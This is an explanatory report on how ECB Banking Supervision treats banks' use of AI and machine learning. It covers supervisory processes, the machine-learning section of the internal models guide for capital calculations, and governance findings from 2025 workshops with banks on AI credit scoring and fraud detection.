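# What ECB Banking Supervision expects of banks that use AI and machine learning

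## How the ECB supervises banks and where AI enters

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area. Since November 2014 it has also supervised the area's largest banks, through a separate arm with its own Supervisory Board, chaired by Claudia Buch. The board drafts supervisory decisions, which take effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects. This supervision is "prudential", meaning that it aims to keep banks solvent, able to pay what they owe, and soundly run. Consumer protection and the fight against money laundering belong mainly to other authorities, which narrows the ECB's interest in AI. The ECB doesn't handle complaints from customers who get bad advice from a bank's chatbot, but it is concerned if the chatbot could cost the bank serious money or if nobody at the bank can say who is responsible for it.

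### Who supervises whom

The ECB supervises banks together with the national supervisors of the participating countries, in a system called the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM). All euro area countries take part, and other EU countries may join. The ECB directly supervises the "significant institutions". A bank usually counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, but it can also qualify because of its importance to its home economy, its cross-border business or a bailout from the euro area's rescue fund. There were about 110 such banks in the ECB's 2024 data. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ECB SREP review findings and supervisory priorities for 2026–2028*, puts the number in the 2025 yearly assessment at 105. National supervisors supervise the smaller banks, which are far more numerous.

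Every significant institution has a Joint Supervisory Team, with staff from the ECB and the national supervisors involved. The team is the bank's day-to-day contact. Its members read the bank's reports, question its managers and follow up on weaknesses until the bank has fixed them. Once a year they use what they have learned in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, or SREP, which scores four areas from 1 (best) to 4 (worst): the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital, and its risks to liquidity and funding.

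Through the SREP, supervisors can order a bank to fix problems, and they set a capital requirement on top of the legal minimum. They express that requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, meaning the bank's loans and other assets scaled by how risky they are. For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, an extra 0.1 percentage points means €100 million more capital. The SREP has no separate score for AI. Supervisors assess an AI tool under the risk it affects, so a model that scores loan applicants comes under credit risk, and a chatbot from an outside software company comes under operational risk.

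Much of this is desk work. For a closer look, the ECB and the national supervisors send inspectors to the bank's premises to examine a particular risk, the internal controls, the business model or the governance, within a set scope and timetable. The Joint Supervisory Team helps plan the inspection and afterwards checks that the bank acts on the findings.

Supervisors also want to know who inside the bank is supposed to catch mistakes. Banks usually divide this responsibility among "three lines of defence". The first line is the business unit that takes the risk, such as a consumer-lending department that uses an AI model to score applicants. Its managers answer for the model's errors. The second line is risk management and compliance, whose staff earn nothing from the loans. They test the model and can object to it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two did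 their jobs. AI makes this arrangement harder to apply in practice, because the second and third lines can only challenge a model if someone in them understands it.

### What an expectation is in law

Most of the relevant rules come from three EU laws. The Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) sets how much capital a bank must hold and the conditions for using its own models to calculate that amount. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage IT risk and use outside technology providers. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies AI systems by the harm they could do and lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

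A supervisory expectation is weaker than any of these. It is the ECB's published view of how a bank should meet existing law, set out in guides, letters and reports on good practice, and it creates no new duty. A bank may depart from an expectation if it meets the underlying law some other way, and the ECB cannot fine a bank merely for ignoring a guide.

In practice the wording of the ECB's powers narrows the gap. The SSM Regulation, the 2013 law that gave the ECB this job, allows it to step in when a bank breaks the rules or is likely to break them within twelve months. The ECB may also step in when the SREP shows that a bank's arrangements do not ensure sound management of its risks. What counts as sound is a matter of judgement, and a bank has to read the expectations to know how the ECB will judge.

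When a bank falls short, supervisors normally start by issuing a finding. According to the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, a programme from late 2025, they then compare the bank's practice with that of other banks, decide how much the weakness matters, and ask the bank to fix it on a timeline they have discussed with it. If the bank falls behind, the ECB may turn the request into a binding measure. Under the SSM Regulation, it can order a bank to strengthen its controls, hold more capital, withhold dividends or restrict parts of its business. It can also order a bank to reduce the risk in its "activities, products and systems", which is wide enough to cover an AI system.

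Penalties are the last step in enforcement. The ECB can fine a bank that breaches directly applicable EU law, such as the CRR, up to 10% of its yearly turnover or twice the profit it made from the breach. If a bank disregards a binding ECB decision, the ECB can charge it for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months. The bank can contest a decision before the ECB's Administrative Board of Review or in the EU courts, but an expectation is much harder to contest because it is not binding.

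The ECB's handling of climate risk shows that banks can face deadlines for meeting non-binding expectations. In 2019, by the ECB's count, fewer than a quarter of euro area banks had considered climate and environmental risks. A 2022 review found that almost 80% of banks had either basic practices for managing these risks or none. The ECB then set deadlines for banks to meet its expectations, with interim ones in 2023 and a final one at the end of 2024. Supervisors are still following up with banks that are behind. A bank would therefore have been badly mistaken to treat the original expectations as optional. Supervision of AI is at a much earlier stage and may or may not develop in the same way.

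### The working cycle

The cycle begins with the data the ECB collects from banks every year on their use of new technologies. In 2025 it stepped up the part on AI and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Supervisors also went back to some banks to ask about particular uses and how much they mattered for the bank's safety. The ECB uses this information, along with the results of the latest SREP, in a wider assessment of the risks banks face.

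The Supervisory Board uses that assessment to set priorities for the next three years. It revises them annually, so each set overlaps with the one before. It can also adjust them at any time if the risks change, according to the ECB's *Priorities & risks* page. The number of priorities fell from three for 2025-27 (ECB, 2024) to two for 2026-28.

Each Joint Supervisory Team then turns the priorities into a work programme for its own bank, the Supervisory Examination Programme, which the bank receives at the start of the year's cycle. The programmes differ a good deal, since the ECB works on the principle "the riskier a bank, the more intense the supervision", but they draw on a few standard exercises. A thematic review covers most supervised banks and is largely for gathering facts and comparing banks. In a targeted review, supervisors put narrower questions to fewer banks, which they choose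 by risk. In a deep dive, one team examines a specific concern about its bank in depth. On-site inspections are the most detailed of these exercises.

The results go into the next SREP, and the more serious findings lead to requests that can escalate to binding measures. The ECB may also use thematic reviews to write new guidance, so what supervisors learn from banks in one year can become an expectation a year or two later. This matters more than usual for AI because the ECB is still forming its view.

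### How many banks use AI

The ECB's yearly data collections covered 107 banks in 2023 and 110 in 2024. In February 2026 the ECB said that more than 85% of banks used AI. In a speech on 22 September 2026, *Digital innovation* (2026), Buch said that over 90% of supervised banks had some kind of AI tool and 85% had generative AI. The ECB repeated these figures in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), for a November meeting with the euro area's finance ministers.

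The February figure of 85 covered AI of any kind, including the statistical fraud filters that banks have run for years, while the September figure of 85 covered only generative AI.

These figures are shares of banks, so they measure how widely AI has spread but not how much depends on it. A bank whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot counts the same as a bank whose loan decisions rest on a machine-learning model. The ECB lists fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer service as typical uses, and a failure in credit assessment would do far more damage to a bank's balance sheet than a failure in document analysis. The ECB's phrase "virtually all banks" also slightly overstates its figure of "more than 90%", since up to ten of the 110 banks could be using no AI at all. Still, AI is no longer confined to a few adventurous banks, and a supervisor that wanted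 to examine only the banks using it would have to examine nearly all of them.

### AI in the supervisory priorities

The ECB set two priorities for 2026-28. The first is resilience to geopolitical risks and economic uncertainty, and the second is operational resilience and sound information and communication technology (ICT). Under these priorities, the ECB lists five weaknesses that it expects banks to address, from lending standards to cybersecurity. It covers AI separately from these weaknesses, under a heading at the end of the second priority. That heading sets out a "medium to long-term" strategy on banks' digital plans, particularly their AI plans, and the related governance and risk management.

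Banks that adopt AI should have a strategy that covers both the opportunities and the risks, and controls to match. The ECB wants banks to prioritise digitalisation to stay competitive, and it expects AI to improve risk management and save money through automation. But it worries that the risks will become more noticeable as use spreads. It attributes that spread partly to cheaper model development and cloud storage, and partly to competition between banks.

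Supervisors had so far looked mainly at credit scoring and fraud detection. For 2026-28 the ECB said it would keep monitoring AI in general and look more closely at generative AI, which it called nascent but potentially very disruptive. The work it listed was modest: workshops with selected banks on their generative AI applications, and cooperation with the European Banking Authority and the national authorities that enforce the AI Act. By comparison, its plans for cybersecurity and outside providers included two campaigns of on-site inspections, simulated attacks on banks' systems, a review of how banks manage changes to their IT, and an in-depth look at their dependence on cloud companies. Supervisors were still asking banks to explain generative AI to them, and the ECB wrote that the work would help it develop "a future supervisory approach".

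AI also comes up under the other headings. The ECB warned that a bank could make its own systems vulnerable if it underestimates the security risks of an AI application before deploying it. It also pressed banks to fix how they collect and report risk data, and noted that banks with good data are better placed to use AI. The ECB had raised the data problem before and saw slow progress on it. A bank could therefore receive a finding that bears directly on its AI plans but doesn't mention AI.

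In a letter of July 2026, the ECB asked every bank it supervises to submit an action plan by the end of October 2026 on the cyber risks from frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. In its overview for the finance ministers, the ECB explained that such models make it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses in IT systems, and that it was now assessing the plans. The published programme for 2026-28 had not included such a request. Within the previous year, the ECB had been planning workshops with only a few banks, about the AI they use themselves rather than AI that others might use against them.

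On 19 November 2026 the ECB published its next set of priorities, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026). The headline of that day's ECB press release (2026) announced broadly stable capital requirements for 2027 and priorities centred on banks' "financial and operational resilience". This focus is close to the two themes for 2026-28, so the broad framework seems to have stayed the same. It is unclear from the headline whether AI keeps its separate long-term heading or is now listed among the immediate weaknesses. There is a strong case for moving at least the cyber side of AI there. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the latest SREP found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores.

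### Is the ECB technology-neutral?

In its priorities for 2026-28, the ECB said that its focus "will remain technology-neutral and focused on the use cases and risks". Under this approach, supervisors judge what a bank does with a tool and what could go wrong, whatever the tool is. For example, a credit score has to separate good borrowers from bad ones whether it comes from a decades-old scorecard or a neural network.

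The ECB's promise of neutrality is odd in a discussion of AI. If neutrality means ignoring which technology a bank uses, the ECB is plainly not neutral. It holds workshops on AI but not on spreadsheets, although banks have surely lost money through spreadsheets too. It singled out AI among new technologies, then generative AI within AI, and in 2026 it wanted a plan from every bank about the dangers of one class of models.

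It is fairer to read the promise as one to apply the same standard, not to give the same amount of attention. Supervisors have decades of experience with simple statistical models and very little with language models, so it makes sense for them to spend more time on language models while holding both to the same law. In the same document, the ECB said it would also watch stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value) and talk to banks about them, for much the same reason.

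This defence works up to a point. Supervisory attention is itself a burden, because workshops, data requests and action plans take up staff time. The same standard can also be harder to meet with some models than with others. If a bank must understand its own model, for example, a neural network demands far more work than a ten-variable scorecard. The ECB also wrote that its work on AI should "pave the way for potential adjustments to the supervisory toolkit", and any adjustments that result from workshops on generative AI will probably be specific to that technology. The ECB already treats machine learning separately in the models used to calculate a bank's capital requirements. Its guide sets expectations for machine learning by name and excludes logistic regression, an older method, from the definition.

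## Machine learning in the models that set a bank's capital

A bank can calculate its capital requirement for credit risk with fixed risk weights from the CRR, or with its own statistical models under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Banks' own models covered about 60% of significant institutions' risk-weighted assets for credit risk in June 2024, according to a press release on the ECB's guide to internal models (ECB, 2025). That is roughly €3.7 trillion, on which the legal minimum of 8% is about €300 billion of capital.

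### From borrower data to capital

For a mortgage model, for example, the bank gathers data on past borrowers, such as their income, loan size and any missed payments, and records who defaulted. It uses these data to build a model that ranks borrowers by risk. Traditionally this is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability. The bank then sorts borrowers into grades and gives each grade a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower in it defaults within one year. The CRR requires the bank to base each PD on a long-run average of one-year default rates, with at least five years of history (Fraisse and Hurlin, 2024, *Modèles internes des banques pour le calcul du capital réglementaire (IRB)*).

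The bank also needs the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. For retail loans such as mortgages, the CRR turns these numbers into capital per euro lent, K:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and the law fixes it at 0.15 for mortgages. The whole N(…) term is the default rate in a year so bad that the formula assumes only one like it in a thousand. Subtracting PD removes the losses of an average year, which the bank should cover from its provisions. The formula also included a multiplier of 1.06 until a 2024 revision of the CRR removed it, as the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules under the CRR, notes in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation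 (EU) No 529/2014* (2026).

A bank that lowers its probability-of-default estimates also lowers its own capital requirement, so it can't be the only judge of those estimates. The Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR) requires it to get its supervisor's permission before using an internal ratings-based (IRB) model, and again before making a material change to it.

### How the guide came to cover machine learning

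The ECB wrote the first version of its guide in 2017 for a large review of banks' models, which aimed to reduce differences in capital that differences in risk could not explain. It published a full version in 2019 and has revised it several times since. In July 2025, version 4.0 added Section 9 on machine learning (ML). The ECB (2026) published the current version, 4.1, in June, keeping that section and removing only material on an unrelated parameter.

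The EBA had already addressed many of the same issues. It consulted banks in 2021 and published recommendations in *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), but it received only 14 responses and warned readers to treat its conclusions with caution. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the ECB (2025) said it added the new section partly because banks still wanted to know what their own supervisor would accept.

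The ECB held virtual round tables in late 2024 instead of a public consultation. About 90 banks made 200 comments on the revised guide as a whole, according to the ECB's *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025). The ECB's examples of passages it adjusted in response do not include machine learning.

### Which models count, and how much

The ECB applies the term "machine learning" to models that have many parameters, can represent highly non-linear functions or may need large amounts of training data. It describes these models as highly complex and hard to explain. Typical examples are random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and neural networks. The boundary is a little arbitrary. A logistic regression with hundreds of transformed variables can be harder to follow than a small random forest, but Section 9 does not apply to the regression.

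The ECB's demands grow with the complexity of the model and the role of ML in it. A bank that uses ML only to prepare data has to demonstrate less than one whose ML model ranks the borrowers. Other things being equal, though, the ECB considers a model with ML more likely to be material, which means more reporting to managers and more checking. It also expects everyone who deals with the model, from developers to board members, to understand enough to do their job. A subsidiary that has to calculate its own capital requirement needs people with that knowledge too.

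### Data and the choice of complexity

Before training a model, a bank should check its data for missing values and possible sources of bias. The ECB also considers it best practice to set standards for judging whether the type, amount and source of the data suit the technique, for instance when the bank uses text or artificially generated records.

The CRR's requirement for historical data is often a bigger obstacle. Fraisse and Hurlin point out that many newer data sources, such as social networks, do not go back five years. This helps explain why banks that use ML in IRB models mostly use it to rank borrowers. One respondent told the EBA that a bank can rank borrowers with a shorter data series but needs long-run averages to set PDs.

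The bank must justify the complexity of its model. The ECB expects the bank to weigh complexity against the gain in performance, but also lets it count other benefits, such as more efficient decisions. The EBA recommends against an overly complex model where a simpler one gives similar results. Neither authority sets a minimum gain, so a bank cannot know in advance whether a 1% improvement, for example, would be enough. The bank must also justify each extra input, and the ECB expects developers to ask people in the lending business whether the inputs make economic sense.

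### Overfitting

A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones. If three dentists in one town happened to default, the model may rate dentists in that town as bad risks. This is called overfitting, and it makes a model look more accurate on old borrowers than it will be on new ones.

The usual remedy, which the ECB expects, is to test the model on borrowers whom the developers left out of the training data. But developers also choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. If they try 500 combinations and keep the one that does best on the test sample, that sample is no longer a fair test. The ECB therefore expects the bank's validators to use data that the developers used neither to train the model nor to choose its settings, and to test the model on data from a different period as well.

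Even without overfitting in the usual sense, a model tends to make smaller errors on its training data than on the wider population. The ECB points out that this biases estimates of the probability of default (PD) when banks use the same data to train the model that ranks borrowers and to measure the default rate in each grade, as they commonly do. Because the model was trained on data showing who defaulted, it will have put some unlucky borrowers in the bad grade and some lucky ones in the good grade, so the PD comes out too low for the good grade and too high for the bad one.

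This is a problem even though the total number of defaults doesn't change, as an invented example shows. A bank has two mortgage grades of equal size, with an LGD of 20% and an R of 0.15. It measures PDs on the training data and then on fresh data.

| | PD, training data | Capital | PD, fresh data | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good grade | 0.2% | 0.64% | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Bad grade | 3.8% | 4.55% | 3.5% | 4.35% |
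| Average | 2.0% | 2.60% | 2.0% | 2.80% |

The average probability of default (PD) is 2.0% in both cases, but the capital requirement calculated from the training data is about 7% too low. On €10 billion of mortgages, the bank would hold about €20 million too little capital. This happens because required capital rises less than proportionally with PD. Lowering the good grade's PD from 0.5% to 0.2% reduces required capital by 0.61% of the amount lent, while raising the bad grade's PD by the same 0.3 percentage points adds only 0.20%.

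If the bank could not tell its borrowers apart and gave everyone a PD of 2.0%, the formula would require 3.13%. Better ranking legitimately lowers the requirement, here to 2.80%. Reusing the training data lowers it further, and the two reductions look the same in the bank's accounts. The ECB asks banks to assess this bias and deal with it, but lets them choose the method. The obvious solution is to hold back some borrowers for the second step. This is difficult for loans that rarely default, because the bank has few defaults to divide between the two steps.

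### Replication and explanation

The ECB wants a bank's documentation to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the model. Many ML techniques use random numbers, so the bank should store the seeds used to generate them. Some techniques also give different results if the same borrowers appear in a different order in the data, in which case the bank should store the order too.

A bank that can rebuild a model may still not understand it. The CRR requires risk estimates to be plausible and intuitive, which is easy to check when a regression shows that missed payments raise the PD. If the link between inputs and output is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation tools. Across all borrowers, these tools should show how much each input contributes and how the output varies with it. For a single borrower, they should show what the main inputs contributed to that prediction,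 for example that two missed payments account for most of a poor rating.

Shapley values are a common tool for explaining a model's predictions. They divide a prediction among the inputs according to each one's average contribution when added to different combinations of the others. The ECB says any explanation must at least be "robust, accurate and actionable". An actionable explanation is one the recipient can use, for example to correct a rating. The bank should work out how much detail each recipient needs, since a board member needs less than a validator. The bank must also document the weaknesses of its explanation tools, particularly those that are themselves models.

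### Validation and audit

Staff who did not develop the model must validate it before first use and every year afterwards. For ML models, the ECB expects them to check whether the complexity is justified and whether the results remain stable under different settings or another random start. Some checks may need to be more frequent than for a traditional model. A bank that uses a lot of ML may also have to separate its validators from its developers more firmly, for example by having the two groups report to different senior managers.

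Under Section 9, validators should also examine the explanation tools at least once a year. This check is useful because a tool that gives a plausible but false account of a model will wrongly reassure everyone who relies on it, and testing only the model's predictions would not reveal the problem.

The ECB expects internal auditors to treat a highly complex or self-updating model as higher risk and typically to include an in-depth review of it in their annual plan. It recommends extra audits if something unexpected happens.

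### The use test and human overrides

Under the CRR's "use test", internal ratings must play an essential role in a bank's own credit approval and risk management. If a bank used one model for lending and calculated capital with another that showed less risk, supervisors would have good reason to distrust the second. The ECB therefore expects a bank to explain why if it leaves part of an ML model out of its own decisions.

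Using the same model for both capital and lending has risks too. The bank might introduce bias by updating the lending version more often or adding data on customers' online behaviour. The EBA also expects the AI Act to affect capital models indirectly, through the link with lending decisions that the use test requires.

Staff can override a model by changing its inputs or the rating it produces. A loan officer may do this because they know that a company has lost its main customer. The ECB expects staff to consult the explanation tools first, so that they know what the model has already taken into account, and to record what it missed. If possible, the bank should measure whether overrides improve the ratings. If staff override the model too often or keep giving poor reasons, the bank should treat this as a strong sign of a problem with the model's design, especially its complexity.

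### Changing a model, and models that change themselves

Under EU rules, a bank needs approval for material model changes, must give notice of smaller ones at least two months ahead, and can report minor ones afterwards. The ECB generally expects a first switch from a largely traditional design to a mostly ML-based one to be material. Such a switch replaces the method that ranks borrowers, so two people who shared a grade may now get different ones. The ECB's approval of the old method is therefore little evidence that the new one works.

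This is unlikely to change under the EBA's draft standards of March 2026, which count fewer changes as material. Adding one input, for example, would normally require only notification unless it significantly altered the ranking. A fundamental redevelopment would remain material whatever its effect on capital. In its summary, the consultancy iason (2026) lists "a leap in the complexity of the functional link" among the changes the standards describe, and a move from regression to a neural network fits that description fairly well. The draft still needed the European Commission's endorsement.

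Approval has become faster. The ECB (2026) announced in a March press release that from 1 October 2026 a bank could introduce a material change to a credit risk model soon after submitting a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirmed that the model met the rules. Until the ECB has inspected the model on site, a floor keeps risk weights at 98% or more of their current level. Suppose the bank in the example moved from a sound model requiring 2.80% to an ML model that wrongly gave 2.60%. The floor would hold the requirement at about 2.74%, which removes most of the false saving. The ECB can still insist on an inspection first in "sensitive cases", but it did not say whether a bank's first ML model would be one.

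Some ML models can also retrain themselves as new data arrive. The ECB does not ban these "dynamic models", but a bank must justify using one and monitor how it evolves. The bank must prevent the model from automatically implementing any change that needs approval or advance notice. It must also keep track of small updates, because together they can add up to a material change, which a bank may not split into smaller ones.

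In practice, this removes most of the appeal of a self-updating capital model. The EBA sees little need for one anyway, since credit risk should not change as quickly as market risk. It allows a bank to run one as a challenger alongside the approved model, because the challenger doesn't set capital. In an industry association's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, one member bank reported that it had independently decided not to let its ML models recalibrate automatically.

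### How much banks use it, and what they gain

There are no public figures on how many ML models banks have submitted, or how many the ECB has approved or restricted. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, more than 90% of them because a bank had asked for a first approval or a material change, but it did not say how many involved ML. Older evidence suggests very few. In 2024, Fraisse and Hurlin described the use of ML as marginal in IRB models but widespread in loan decisions. The EBA found the same pattern, although supervisors in several countries suspected that banks used ML to value collateral more often than they had reported.

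One reason may be that the gains are uncertain. In *AI and banks' own funds*, Laporte, Fraisse and Buisson (2022) used France's register of company loans to build ML models for six large banks and compared them with logistic regression. The ML models predicted defaults about as well as logistic regression did. Only neural networks reduced capital noticeably, because they were better at telling low-risk companies apart. In the example above, a small change in PD has the largest effect on capital for low-risk companies, so a supervisor would want to be sure that such a reduction was real.

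Fraisse and Hurlin are more positive about ML's predictive performance. In their reading of the research, some ML methods, especially those that combine many models, predict significantly better than the methods banks use now, though the gains level off as complexity rises. They found that ML increased capital requirements for some portfolios and reduced them for others. They worry that it could therefore widen the differences between banks' requirements, which the latest CRR reform was meant to narrow. Both papers predate Section 9, and Fraisse worked on both, so they support only a tentative conclusion.

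### Objections to the complexity and explainability tests

GBIC, which represents the German banking industry, objected during the EBA's consultation that ML algorithms and data are not inherently more complex than traditional methods, and that complexity depends on the application. The ECB's principle of proportionality partly addresses this objection. But the ECB also includes high complexity in its description of ML and treats the use of ML as a reason to rate a model as more complex. A bank with a simple ML model therefore has to argue that its model does not deserve the higher rating.

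The ECB says that banks need not follow "best practice" if they comply with the law in another way. In Section 9, it uses that label for data standards and for IT systems that can trace a model's decisions, but it words its demands on complexity and explainability as expectations and ties them to particular articles of the CRR. A bank that rejected these expectations would still have to show that its estimates were plausible and intuitive.

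Fraisse and Hurlin's more fundamental criticism is that an explanation tool applied after training may not describe faithfully how the model works, and that two tools can give inconsistent explanations of the same model. The ECB's requirements for accuracy, documented weaknesses and a yearly check address this risk, but they cannot correct an unfaithful tool. Fraisse and Hurlin prefer that banks use ML models that people can interpret directly, and they cite studies in which such models estimated credit risk as accurately as the best black-box models.

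If those results also hold for banks' own portfolios, a bank would find it hard to justify a black-box model under the ECB's complexity test, because a simpler model would perform as well. The ECB does not require banks to try an interpretable model first, but an inspector could reasonably ask why a bank hadn't.

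## Governance and risk control of AI outside the capital models

A bank needs the ECB's permission to use a model that calculates its capital requirements, but not one that only decides who gets a loan or which card payments to block. Supervisors may not learn of such a tool until long after the bank has started using it with customers. The bank's own managers and control staff are therefore the main safeguard, and the ECB spends more effort on how they manage and control the tool than on the tool itself.

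The legal basis is the Capital Requirements Directive (CRD), a companion to the CRR that each country has written into its own law. It requires robust governance, clear lines of responsibility and effective risk management, and it makes the board answerable for them. The EBA's guidelines add detail.

A hypothetical bank receives 100,000 consumer loan applications a year, which loan officers assess with the help of an old scorecard. The bank wants to replace the scorecard with gradient boosting, a technique that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The new tool would approve or reject most applications in seconds. It would not be used in the bank's capital models.

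### Strategy and cost

Supervisors would first ask why the bank has the tool. The ECB's *Digitalisation* (2024) lists 14 criteria for judging how well a bank manages its digital projects, covering its business model, governance and risk management. The ECB began the work behind these criteria with a 2022 survey of large banks. According to Finextra's *ECB to monitor digital transformation efforts at banks*, almost all of the 105 banks had a digital strategy, which typically took up a fifth of the IT budget, but the ECB also found shortcomings. Supervisors followed up with targeted reviews of 21 banks and ten on-site inspections.

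The ECB accepts a digital strategy either as a separate document or as part of the business plan. It expects a bank to set profitability targets for its main digital projects or, where it can't, to explain how they help other projects create value. The bank should also budget over several years, justify its spending, and find out why it missed any targets. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Pedro Machado (2026), an ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, said that an unclear strategy or cost-benefit analysis is a red flag, but ambition is not.

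Suppose the invented bank's tool costs €3 million to build and €1 million a year to run. The bank lends €480 million a year this way and loses 60% of each loan that defaults. If the tool cuts the default rate from 3.0% to 2.7%, it saves about €0.9 million a year, which is less than the running costs. The project pays only if it also saves staff time. Saving 20 minutes per application at €40 an hour is worth another €1.3 million a year, and the bank then recovers its investment in about two and a half years. A supervisor would want to see this calculation before launch and again a year later, with actual figures for the time saved.

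In 2024 the ECB had seen only a few banks starting to measure how digital projects affect profit. One calculated a "digital dividend", the revenue from products sold digitally minus the cost of the digital projects. This probably overstates the projects' benefit, since some of those customers would have bought the same product in a branch.

### What 13 banks told the ECB

The best public evidence on how banks control these tools comes from workshops that the ECB held in 2025. It chose 13 banks, from nine countries, that had already reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Supervisors sent each bank questions in advance and then met its staff for three to four hours. They planned no follow-up with individual banks, which may have encouraged frankness but also meant that nobody checked the answers. The ECB's slides of detailed results, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025),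 describe the findings as self-reported and not a supervisory assessment. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, warn against generalising from such a small sample.

Although the sample is small, it includes most of the significant institutions that use AI for credit scoring. Ten of the 13 banks did so, and according to the ECB they make up about 67% of all significant institutions with such a tool in production. This implies a total of only about 15 banks, out of some 110. An overlapping group of ten used AI for fraud detection, but they were only about 26% of the banks that did so. The main weakness of the evidence on credit scoring is therefore that it relies on what the banks told the ECB.

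The banks used models based on decision trees for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection. None used generative AI for either. Most had built their own models, and those with AI credit scoring often kept their older tools running alongside, at least for a time.

### Who answers for the tool

In the invented bank, data scientists build the tool, the IT department runs it, the consumer-lending department uses it and the risk department tests it. If defaults double, each group can plausibly blame another. For example, lending staff can say they followed the score, and the data scientists can say they met their accuracy target.

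Machado called this "fragmented ownership" and said supervisors still come across it. The ECB wants banks to assign responsibility clearly, up to board level. Its 2024 criteria also call for non-executive directors to question executives about digital plans, and for pay to take internal controls into account. For instance, if the head of data science earns a bonus for launching by June, a supervisor might ask what happens to the bonus when the risk department wants another month of tests.

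Nine of the 13 workshop banks managed AI risk entirely within their existing risk function, and only one had a separate unit for all AI risks. About half had a dedicated AI policy or committee. Some had appointed a Chief AI Officer, which Singh and colleagues describe as an emerging way to reinforce accountability. The role is useful when the officer makes sure that every AI tool has an owner, but it could weaken accountability if the officer becomes the owner of them all, because business heads, such as the head of consumer lending, could then hold the officer responsible for problems with their tools. The ECB says that the effectiveness of these new arrangements is "yet to be measured".

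### Limits and checks before launch

A bank's risk appetite is the amount of risk its board is willing to take, usually expressed as a set of limits. Machado expects it to reflect the risks of AI clearly. The invented bank might cap the share of loans the tool can approve without a person, or set a maximum gap between predicted and actual defaults. The ECB also accepts qualitative indicators for risks that are hard to measure, but it wants thresholds that require a decision when the bank crosses them.

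The second line of defence should then assess the tool before launch. Many banks would do this through their usual approval procedure for new products. The ECB considers it sound practice for risk management and compliance to take part in that approval, and has seen banks where the control functions have a veto. A supervisor looking at the invented bank would ask for the risk department's written opinion, and perhaps for an example of a project the department had stopped or changed.

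The assessment has to cover the tool's effect on the bank's other models. A loan-approval tool changes who gets a loan, so models built on data about earlier customers may become less reliable. The ECB has seen institutions that allow no new product until model validators have confirmed its effect on existing models. This rule is sensible even for a tool with no formal role in calculating capital requirements, because the loans it approves become part of the loan book that those requirements cover.

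### Monitoring and human oversight

None of the 13 banks let a model continue learning after deployment. This keeps the model stable and makes it easier to audit, but it can go out of date. If interest rates rise or a new website attracts younger applicants, the patterns in the old data may no longer hold. Machado wants banks to monitor performance continuously and to have clear procedures for escalating and fixing problems when a model behaves unexpectedly.

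The example bank can't rely on defaults alone, because they may take a year or more to appear. It could also watch for missed first payments and changes in the mix of applicants. It should decide in advance how bad the results must be before it returns to the scorecard, and who can order the switch. The ECB found that few of the workshop banks had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures in fraud detection, or automated tools for validating those models. The banks relied on their ordinary model risk controls.

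Banks said that people remained central to the process, but they meant different things by it, as their answers to the ECB show.

| Human involvement | Banks, credit scoring | Banks, fraud detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Staff review the AI's decisions | 1 | 5 |
| AI supports a decision that staff make | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

Banks sometimes fully automate small consumer loans and involve people more when the loan is larger or the product more complex. In some cases, the "human in the loop" only explained the credit decision to customers who asked. This may help the customer, but it does not provide a check on the tool, which has already made the decision.

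### Explanations that people can use

According to Machado, technical documentation alone does not make a model explainable. Decision-makers must understand what drives its results, and risk managers must be able to challenge those results, auditors to review them independently, and senior managers to take responsibility for how the bank uses them. Machado said a bank cannot truly control a model if it can't explain the model's behaviour in terms that matter for decisions.

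Six of the workshop banks called their credit-scoring AI fully explainable, three called it partially explainable and none called it unexplainable. These answers are hard to interpret because the ECB found that the banks had no common understanding of "explainable". Some banks could name the factors behind a result but could not describe the decision process in detail. Singh and colleagues add that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models reached results.

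Suppose the invented tool rejects an applicant mainly because they moved to their current address recently. That explanation might be enough for a letter to the applicant, but a risk manager needs to know more, such as whether moving house really predicts default or whether the tool is using it as a stand-in for being young or a recent immigrant. If it is a stand-in, the pattern may stop holding as soon as the bank's customers change, and using it may also be unlawful discrimination.

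### Data quality and bias

The ECB expects a bank to also apply its risk data standards to digital projects. Each set of data should have an owner, the bank should be able to trace where the data came from and what happened to them, and someone independent should check them. Only a few workshop banks said they applied data management standards to AI effectively and adapted them to its needs. Some had begun to require AI models to use designated authoritative sources unless an exception was approved.

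Bias matters to a prudential supervisor if it makes a bank underestimate risk. Machado warned that historical data on retail borrowers may contain structural biases, which can lead a bank to systematically misprice loans or build up concentrations of risk.

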